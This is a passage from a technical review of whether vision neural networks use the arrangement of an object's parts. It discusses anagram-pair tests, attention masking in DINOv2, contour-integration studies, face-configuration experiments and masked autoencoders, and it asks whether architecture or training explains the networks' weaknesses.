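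*Semantic Apertures* (2026) provides independent evidence that a network with a high shape bias may be no better at recognizing shapes. It tested models on pictures that keep only an object's shape, with all 1,000 ImageNet labels to choose from. An ordinary ResNet-50 named 32.2% of the pictures, one trained on stylized images named 21.3%, and an adversarially trained one named 12.4%. SigLIP2, a newer version of SigLIP, named 65.1%. The pictures keep the local contours, so they don't test whether models use the arrangement of those contours.

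#### Links to other tests

The Configural Shape Score also predicted performance on four other tests better than shape bias did.

| Other test | Correlation with Configural Shape Score | Correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects in noisy images | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Relying on the object more than the background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Relying on phase, which carries an image's layout | 0.73 | 0.52 |
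| Range of detail used for recognition | 0.83 | 0.55 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the test treated the 86 models as independent. Ten are ResNet-50s that differ only in the strength of their adversarial training, and eight are versions of DINOv2. Large models with extensive training may also do well on most tests for reasons unrelated to arrangement.

### Blocking attention between distant patches

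Transformers allow a direct test of how far information has to travel. A transformer divides an image into small patches and processes them in a series of blocks. In each block, a step called attention updates every patch with information from the others. An extra element, the class token, gathers information about the whole image for the final answer.

Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one block of DINOv2 at a time. In one condition, each patch could receive information only from patches at most one or two steps away, counting horizontal and vertical steps. In the other, it could receive information only from patches beyond that distance. They left the class token's own attention unrestricted.

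Blocking distant patches sharply reduced the Configural Shape Score and changed the class token, most of all in the middle blocks. Blocking nearby patches had little or no effect. The transformer trained on labels depended less on distant patches, although its score of 23.6% had less room to fall.

The two conditions remove different amounts of information. DINOv2 divides the image into 256 patches, and a patch in the middle of the image has only 12 others within two steps. Blocking the distant patches removes 243 patches, while blocking the nearby ones removes at most 13. Some of the difference may therefore come from the number of patches blocked rather than their distance. A fairer test would let each patch use a dozen distant patches chosen at random.

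"Distant" also overstates the separation between the patches. Each patch is 14 pixels wide, so two patches three steps apart can lie within the same 64-pixel tile. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs to combine information over more than about 30 pixels, but it doesn't show that DINOv2 needs to combine information from across the whole animal.

Blocking distant patches in only one block might have had too small an effect to detect in larger versions of DINOv2, so Doshi and colleagues also blocked them in every block before a chosen point, or in every block after it. The middle blocks again mattered most in all four sizes of the model. This supports their view that the early blocks process patches separately and the middle ones reinterpret them in context.

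### From shared pieces to shared categories

Attention masking does not work on convolutional networks, so Doshi and colleagues compared each layer's responses to the two pictures in a pair. They used three kinds of pairs, with 60 of each. The first kind had the same pieces but showed different animals, such as a wolf and its elephant anagram. The second had different pieces and showed different animals, and the third had different pieces but showed the same animal.

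In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures with the same pieces produced the most similar responses. Just after the middle of the network, two pictures of the same animal began to produce more similar responses than two pictures of different animals. By the last layers, the shared pieces made no difference, so the responses to a wolf and its elephant anagram were no more similar than the responses to any other wolf and elephant.

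ResNet-50 never made this change. In every layer, pictures with the same pieces produced the most similar responses, and even in the last layer, sharing a category had only a slight effect. This agrees with the local contour feature hypothesis and suggests that the problem lies in ResNet-50's features as well as in its final classification step, which caused much of the early trouble with silhouettes.

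Across all the models, those with higher Configural Shape Scores responded more to the category in their last layer (correlation 0.80) and less to the shared pieces (−0.70). These correlations are partly built in, because a model that names both pictures correctly must respond differently to them near its output, whatever information it uses. The result is more informative for DINOv2, which learned without category labels. Its versions showed stronger correlations (0.94 and −0.86), but there are only eight of them.

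### Position and content inside two transformers

A follow-up from the same group, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), looks for the reason DINOv2 does so much better than a transformer trained on labels. It splits the response to each patch into three parts:

f<sub>p</sub>(x) = m + s<sub>p</sub> + c<sub>p</sub>(x)

Here f<sub>p</sub>(x) is the response to the patch at position p in image x, and m is the average response over all images and positions. The positional part, s<sub>p</sub>, is the average response at position p minus m. The content part, c<sub>p</sub>(x), is what remains. Suppose a feature's average response is 2 overall and 3 in the top left corner, and its response to the top left corner of one photograph is 7. Then m is 2, the positional part is 1 and the content part is 4.

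The researchers applied this to 5,000 ImageNet images. In DINOv2, the positional parts formed a two-dimensional grid in every layer, so neighbouring image patches stayed neighbours in the network. In the transformer trained on labels, the grid had collapsed almost to a line by the fifth layer. Such a network keeps much less information about which patches are above, below or beside each other.

The content parts also differed, changing steadily from layer to layer in DINOv2 but staying similar between the early and late layers of the other transformer. The researchers suggest that DINOv2 goes from detecting an eye to registering an eye in a face, whereas the other network only refines its detection of the eye.

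This is a plausible account of how a transformer could use arrangement, and *When Models See Wholes* describes the same pattern in high-scoring models. But the detailed comparison covers only two transformers, which were trained differently, and the researchers did not test whether restoring the grid in the weaker model would improve its score. This account may not explain convolutional networks either, because they keep their features in a grid through most of their layers. ResNet-50 has an intact 7×7 grid just before its averaging step, yet it got only 12 pairs right.

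### Painted animals and unmatched models

All the pictures are black paintings of nine kinds of animal, so the scores may not apply to man-made objects or ordinary photographs. The style could also favour SigLIP, which learned from captioned images that probably included many paintings, over ResNet-50, which learned from ImageNet photographs. Doshi and colleagues reply that even models with low scores can name single anagram pictures, so the style cannot be the main problem, but they do not give the accuracy on single pictures. ResNet-50 named both pictures correctly in 12 of the 72 pairs, so it could have named at most 84 of the 144 pictures (58%), and possibly far fewer.

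The quality of the paintings matters too, because one unclear animal spoils a whole pair. In *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026), more than 40 people rated how clearly anagrams from several generators showed each object. With only one or two denoising steps, the paper's own generator made pictures too blurred to show the intended objects properly. Doshi and colleagues used a slower method, and people's success with their pictures suggests that most were clear. A model trained on more varied images might still recognize the unclear ones better.

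The paper is also unclear about whether the tiles were rotated. The formulas only move them, but one passage also mentions rotation. Rotating a tile would change the direction of every contour in it, and since networks are sensitive to direction, the two pictures would then differ in their local features as well as their arrangement.

Vision-language models are a natural next test because the best scores came from models that had learned from captions. The closest evidence is from *GestaltBench*, which requires the viewer to join scattered cues, though its pictures are not anagrams. The full test has 12 kinds of picture, including animals drawn with typed symbols and words hidden in scenes. Eleven vision-language models averaged 18.7% and the best scored 29.7%, while seven people averaged 66.4% on a sample. The models averaged 78.4% on ordinary photographs of animals, so they could recognize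 the animals. Some of the other tasks also require knowing Chinese idioms or recognizing a particular person, so failure to use arrangement does not fully explain the low average.

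## Training and architectures that make networks use the arrangement of parts

Some transformers that learned from captions or unlabelled images can tell a wolf from an elephant when both are made of the same tiles, while ResNet-50 mostly cannot. There are two main explanations for why ordinary convolutional networks make so little use of how parts are arranged. One is that convolution is poorly suited to abstract relations. The other is that ImageNet's labels can be learned from fragments, so training never rewards anything more.

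### Design or training

Baker and colleagues make the fullest case for the first explanation in their 2023 paper on relations. A convolutional filter adds up particular values in particular places, so it can easily learn a concrete relation, such as a black patch between two white ones. The abstract version of that relation is any patch between two matching ones, whatever their colours. To learn this version, a network must represent the relation separately from the things it relates. Global shape is abstract in this way, as the square of dots showed. Baker and colleagues suspect that networks will need some form of symbolic processing to learn abstract relations. Kubilius and colleagues had earlier suggested the milder change of adding layers that explicitly represent an object's structure.

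The second explanation concerns training, which adjusts a network's weights towards whichever features separate the categories most easily. In 2020 Baker and colleagues suggested that global shape is "almost never the simplest way to discriminate between static images". People also use shape to work out what they can do with an object, but a network that only assigns labels never has to do this.

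Baker and colleagues think convolution and training may both be obstacles, but the two explanations predict different results. If convolution is the obstacle, new training should teach a convolutional network only particular patterns, and the network should fail when the parts change. A different architecture should do better even with ordinary training. If training is the obstacle, an ordinary convolutional network should learn to use the arrangement of parts once its task depends on it, while a new architecture trained on the same labels should still rely on fragments.

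The earlier experiments only partly test these predictions. Recurrent connections did not make CORnet sensitive to flipped halves of animal silhouettes, so changing the architecture is not always enough. AlexNet's failure after retraining on circles and squares fits both explanations, because the network could still classify the training figures using local features.

A network might use the arrangement of parts by joining neighbouring fragments into a contour, measuring the distances between familiar parts, or representing the layout of a whole object regardless of what its parts look like. A network that can do one of these may be unable to do the others.

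### Objects reduced to contour fragments

People can recognize a frying pan from a broken outline because they join the pieces into a continuous contour, an ability called contour integration. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 people with 1,038 models on pictures of objects with broken outlines.

The pictures started as photographs of 48 everyday objects from twelve categories, such as hats, bananas and sewing machines. Filters measured the strength and direction of the contour at each point. A program then placed short line segments along the contours, each aligned with the edge beneath it, until no more would fit without overlapping. Eight other versions used fewer segments, down to 12% of that maximum. A second set of pictures replaced the segments with round dots, which show where a contour is but not its direction.

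Half the people saw the segments and half saw the dots. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise. People then chose one of twelve names, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. For models that give ImageNet labels, Lonnqvist and colleagues matched the labels to the twelve categories. They also trained a simple classifier on each model's late responses, using 120 other fragmented pictures at each level.

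The table combines segments and dots. Its values come from lines that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of fragments. The model averages exclude the models they trained themselves.

| Fragments, as a share of the maximum | People | Models, own labels | Models, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

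Doubling the number of fragments raised people's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. It raised the models' accuracy by only 6 points when they used a trained classifier and 3 when they used their own labels. The exception was GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, which came close to people's accuracy without any training on fragments. People saw the sparsest pictures first, so practice could have helped them later, but ten others who saw only the fullest fragmented version did equally well.

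The type of network mattered little. Averaged over all the pictures, including complete contours and colour photographs, the best ConvNeXt scored 55% with a trained classifier and the best vision transformer 54%, while people averaged 59%. Convolution therefore does not seem to be what limits networks on this test.

Accuracy correlated much more strongly with the size of the training set (0.81) than with computation per image (0.33). But the training sets ranged from about 500 images to five billion, and a model trained on 500 images can hardly recognize anything, so part of the correlation must reflect general competence. Many of the largest sets also pair images with captions instead of category labels, so size may not be the only reason they help.

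#### Segments and dots

People did better with segments than with dots by about two standard deviations. The models showed a smaller advantage, 1.55 standard deviations with a trained classifier and 0.84 with their own labels. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this advantage an integration bias and use it to measure contour integration. It tended to be larger in models trained on more data (correlation 0.59).

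A weakness of the measure is that each segment shows the contour's direction at one point, which a model could use without joining the segment to its neighbours. A stricter test would keep the segments in place but rotate them so that they no longer lined up. The study included neither this condition nor one that scrambled the object's layout. A model that recognized a pan from a few fragments of its handle would therefore do well on all the study's pictures.

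Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained a small residual network, ResNet-18, on ImageNet photographs and fragmented versions of them. It got better at recognizing fragmented objects and slightly worse with colour photographs. Its shape bias rose above that of the ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, though local contours alone can raise shape bias. Adding complete contours to the training had little effect. The only fragmented pictures used in training were the fullest ones, so the network had learned something that carried over to new photographs and sparser fragments, though the objects still belonged to familiar kinds.

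Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that models need so much data partly because photographers usually choose a clear view of an object. People, by contrast, constantly see things partly hidden behind others. If so, the problem lies in what the training pictures require models to learn, as the training explanation predicts.

### A feed-forward network that learns to join contours

In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) tested whether AlexNet could learn contour integration without feedback or connections between neighbouring units in the same layer. Many researchers have assumed that contour integration needs at least one of these.

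Each display contained 256 small striped patches in a 16-by-16 grid. In half the displays, twelve patches lined up along a hidden path. Each of these displays had a partner in which the same twelve patches stayed in place but pointed in random directions, so only their alignment could reveal the path. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's responses to detect whether a path was present.

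With random weights, no layer of AlexNet scored above 60% on the contour task, where guessing would give 50%. After ordinary ImageNet training the best layer reached 68%, and after further training of all the weights on the task it reached 94.3%. The architecture was the same each time, so it was not what limited the score after ImageNet training.

AlexNet was using the alignment of the patches, not just their similar angles. When the researchers moved patches sideways off the path by 8 pixels, about half a patch's width, accuracy fell almost to chance even though neighbouring patches still pointed in similar directions.

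#### Receptive fields that grow from layer to layer

The architecture did have to meet one condition, which concerned the size of its receptive fields. Doshi and colleagues built four "PinholeNets" with as many layers and filters as AlexNet but much smaller receptive fields. The table compares them after training on the contour task, with the classifier attached to the fifth convolutional layer.

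| Network | Receptive field in the fifth layer | ImageNet accuracy, first choice | Contour detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PinholeNet P11 | 11 pixels | 45.6% | 52.3% |
| PinholeNet P17 | 17 pixels | 49.3% | 57.0% |
| PinholeNet P31 | 31 pixels | 54.5% | 61.8% |
| PinholeNet P33 | 33 pixels | 53.9% | 70.7% |
| AlexNet, half the usual ImageNet training | 195 pixels | 50.2% | 89.3% |
| AlexNet, full ImageNet training | 195 pixels | about 56% | 88.8% |

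The result for the half-trained AlexNet shows that better object recognition is not the only reason AlexNet joins contours better. The table also shows that a wide view adds little to accuracy on ImageNet, since a network whose convolutional units cover 31 pixels classifies photographs almost as well as AlexNet.

A rough calculation shows why a unit that covers four patches can detect a path of aligned patches much more reliably than one that covers two. Neighbouring patches are about 32 pixels apart. Suppose two neighbours count as aligned if the second is within 10° of the angle that would continue the line. A randomly turned patch meets this condition 20 times in 180, or one time in nine. If each of the 256 patches has one neighbour ahead of it, a display without a path contains about 256/9 = 28 aligned pairs by chance, and a real path of twelve patches adds only 11. Runs of four aligned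 patches are much rarer by chance, with an average of about 256/9³ = 0.35 per display, while a path of twelve contains nine.

The calculation also shows why this task does not require global shape. A few aligned neighbours are enough to reveal the path, and the correct answer is the same whether the path is a gentle arc or a zigzag. AlexNet learned to join neighbouring fragments over a fairly long distance, but it did not have to represent the shape they formed.

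#### New curves and new layouts

A version of AlexNet trained only on paths that turned by 20° at each patch could also detect paths that turned by other angles, and its accuracy fell as the curves became tighter, much as people's did. Across 1,000 pairs of displays, the strength of its response correlated at 0.77 with the accuracy of 78 people, close to the limit of 0.79 set by inconsistency in the human answers. A version trained on a wide range of curves correlated at only 0.19, partly because it detected tight curves better than people did. Doshi and colleagues note that neighbouring edges in natural images often differ by about 20°, so people may be tuned to the curves they see most.

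A second experiment depended more on the overall layout. People find it harder to judge whether two short lines are offset to the left or right when a shape surrounds them. Adding copies of the shape on either side makes the task easier, probably because the shapes group together, separately from the lines. Doshi and colleagues trained VGG-19 on pictures in which the lines and shapes were separate, then tested it with the lines inside a shape. With its ImageNet features fixed, the network fell to chance whenever a shape surrounded the lines. When all the weights were retrained, some versions improved steadily as more shapes were added, as people do.

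Only about two of eight training runs showed this pattern clearly. AlexNet could not learn the task, perhaps because its large first-layer filters blur the two lines. The result shows that a feed-forward network can become sensitive to a wider layout and apply that sensitivity to a new arrangement, but not that it does so reliably.

Doshi and colleagues also trained classifiers on the fixed ImageNet features of other networks. ResNet-50 detected the paths about 69% of the time and a vision transformer only 58%. Ordinary training apparently did little to make the transformer use attention to join contours.

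### Recognition under changing conditions

Training a network to detect contours shows what it can learn, but not why it would learn this while recognizing objects. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025) propose in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition* that the arrangement of parts is useful because it stays reliable when viewing conditions change. They trained networks from scratch to identify patterns of letters by either their local features or their arrangement.

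Networks that had learned the arrangement still performed well when the patterns were rotated, resized or made from new features. The new features are the most important test because, under the architecture explanation, a network should fail when the parts change. When both cues were available during training, the arrangement had more influence than the local features. This is evidence against Baker and colleagues' suspicion that a feed-forward network will not use spatial relations when local information is enough.

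Coarse filters might explain some of this success. They would respond to almost any letter as a grey blob, so a network could learn the pattern of blobs regardless of the letters. Such a network would use the layout of the whole pattern, unlike the AlexNet that recognized broken circles from their fragments. But it might fail if the new parts differed greatly in size or brightness. A single rigid template would match poorly after a large rotation, so the networks probably learned something more flexible. Patterns of letters are far simpler than animals, whose parts bend and hide one another.

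Sensitivity to arrangement appeared in the later layers. In *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation*, Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022) showed four convolutional networks scenes containing several objects and found the opposite order. Early layers responded more to changes in the objects' positions, and later layers more to changes in which objects were present.

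The difference may come from how sensitivity is defined. An early layer keeps a detailed map of the image, so moving an object changes which units respond even if the layer represents no relation between objects. A late layer that recognizes the same arrangement after rotation or resizing must have discarded some information about exact position while keeping the relations. The task used for Jang and colleagues' networks also rewarded recognizing arrangements in this way, whereas labelling photographs usually depends more on an object's identity than on its position.

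### Faces and the spacing of their features

Face recognition is an example of a task in which the exact arrangement of parts is useful. Every face has two eyes above a nose and a mouth, so small differences in spacing can help a network tell people apart. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, tested whether two convolutional networks trained on faces had learned to use these differences.

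They edited photographs of 48 women in two ways. To change the spacing, they moved the eyes closer together or further apart, or moved the mouth up or down. To change the features, they replaced the eyes or mouth with another woman's. They then compared the networks' responses to opposite versions of the same face, such as one with the mouth moved up and one with it moved down.

Both networks responded more strongly to changes in spacing than to changes in features. The sizes of their responses had a correlation of 0.92 across the 192 pairs, although their architectures were quite different.

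Strehle and colleagues made the same comparison on the raw pixels to check whether the edits to spacing had simply changed more of the picture. The spacing edits did change the pixels more, but the effect was small, at 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 and 0.81 in the two networks. The networks had therefore increased the difference between spacings but hardly affected the difference between features.

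The study did not include a network trained on objects, so it can't show that face training was responsible. *Distinct Computational Mechanisms Underlie Holistic Processing* (Akbari fathkouhi, 2025) makes that comparison using an illusion in which the identical top halves of two faces can look different to people when the bottom halves differ. The effect disappears when the halves are misaligned. A face-trained convolutional network showed the effect for both faces and line patterns, an object-trained network showed it only for line patterns, and an untrained network showed it for neither. Sensitivity to the whole face thus came from training on faces.

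Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained people and convolutional networks on the same artificial stimuli and reached a similar conclusion. Both developed this kind of whole-object processing when recognizing a stimulus required information about the arrangement of its parts.

These networks measure the distances between familiar parts, which requires more than joining neighbouring fragments but less than representing the layout of arbitrary objects. This ability may also depend on faces being upright. In Akbari fathkouhi's study, inversion disrupted the effect for faces but not for line patterns. A detailed face template that is sensitive to small shifts could produce these results even if the network could not measure the spacing of parts in a new kind of object.

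Faces also differ from the silhouettes in the earlier experiments because the important arrangement is inside the outline. Strehle and colleagues compare this arrangement to the positions of a house's windows, which do little to identify the building as a house. A network trained on ImageNet rarely needs such information.

### Filling in what is missing

A network can also learn about the arrangement of parts without labels, by predicting hidden parts of a picture. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied masked autoencoders, which are transformers that learn by reconstructing missing patches of images, in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*.

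They first tested whether the reconstruction depended on more than the edges of the gap. They hid one segment of a contour, left its two neighbours unchanged and rotated five segments that were further away. The predicted segment changed, often becoming fainter or more blurred. In another test, they hid one dot in a symmetrical pattern and moved its mirror partner up or down. The predicted dot tended to move with it, and became weaker when they disrupted the rest of the pattern. The model was therefore using distant parts of the picture, at least in these simple figures.

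Li and colleagues then tested whether this depended on training. They trained two copies of one trained model for 500 more rounds, one on 100,000 natural photographs and the other on versions of the same photographs with similar texture but disrupted structure. They made these versions with the method from Wen and colleagues' odd-one-out test.

Local and global completion give different results for the test figures. One figure was a cross with an arm hidden. Local completion continues the nearby edge into a straight side with no arm, while global completion follows the symmetry of the whole figure and adds an arm to match the one opposite. The other figure was a circle with lobes around its edge. The table shows the average squared error between each model's reconstruction and each of the two completions.

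| Figure | Model | Error against local completion | Error against global completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | Original | 0.225 | 0.050 |
| Cross | More natural photographs | 0.269 | 0.073 |
| Cross | Disrupted photographs | 0.007 | 0.247 |
| Lobed circle | Original | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| Lobed circle | More natural photographs | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Lobed circle | Disrupted photographs | 0.022 | 0.122 |

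For the cross, the original model and the copy trained on natural photographs both restored the missing arm, but the copy trained on disrupted photographs left it out. The two copies had the same architecture and starting weights, so the difference must come from the later training. The figures were unlike the training photographs, so a tendency learned from natural scenes carried over to simple new shapes.

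Training on disrupted photographs may have made the model worse at drawing missing parts in general, rather than more inclined to continue nearby edges. In both figures, the local completion lacks an arm or a lobe, so a model that just fills the gap with background will match it closely. Li and colleagues found some support for this explanation in another test, where the same model drew much fainter boundaries between the corners of an illusory square. Under either explanation, the model had lost the ability to complete the cross from its overall symmetry.

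Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whole-figure layout, because the visible edges next to the gap cannot show that an arm is missing. But reconstructing an arm is different from using it to name an object. The model is also a transformer, and a convolutional network trained to fill in patches might learn something different.

### What the results say about the two explanations

The results on joining contours and measuring the spacing of facial features clearly favour the training explanation. AlexNet could learn to join contours with no change to its design, and training on faces made convolutional networks sensitive to the whole face, whereas training on objects did not. The claim that convolution prevents a network from using relations between separate places is therefore too strong. Architecture still sets limits, as the PinholeNets show, but AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50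 all have receptive fields wide enough for these tasks.

Training matters a great deal for transformers too. Their scores on anagram pairs ranged widely between models of the same size, and the two masked autoencoders differed only in the pictures they trained on. Attention alone does not make a network use the layout of an object if its task rarely rewards it. Models with some position encodings did better on anagram pairs, which suggests that design can make layout easier to learn.

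Architecture remains a plausible explanation for failures on abstract relations, which can hold between any parts. A contour detector that works on new curves is still given the same striped patches, and a face network is still given eyes and mouths. Jang and colleagues' letter patterns are the best evidence that a convolutional network can recognize an arrangement when its parts change. But AlexNet and ResNet-50 failed to generalize abstract relations to new figures in Baker and colleagues' tests, though narrow training may also explain that failure.

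For whole objects, the question is still open. A decisive experiment would train a convolutional network on categories that differ only in the layout of their parts, while the parts vary in size, contour and texture, and then test it on objects built from parts that were not in the training set. To rule out the use of coarse templates, the experiment would also have to bend the objects or change their proportions while keeping the same parts next to each other.
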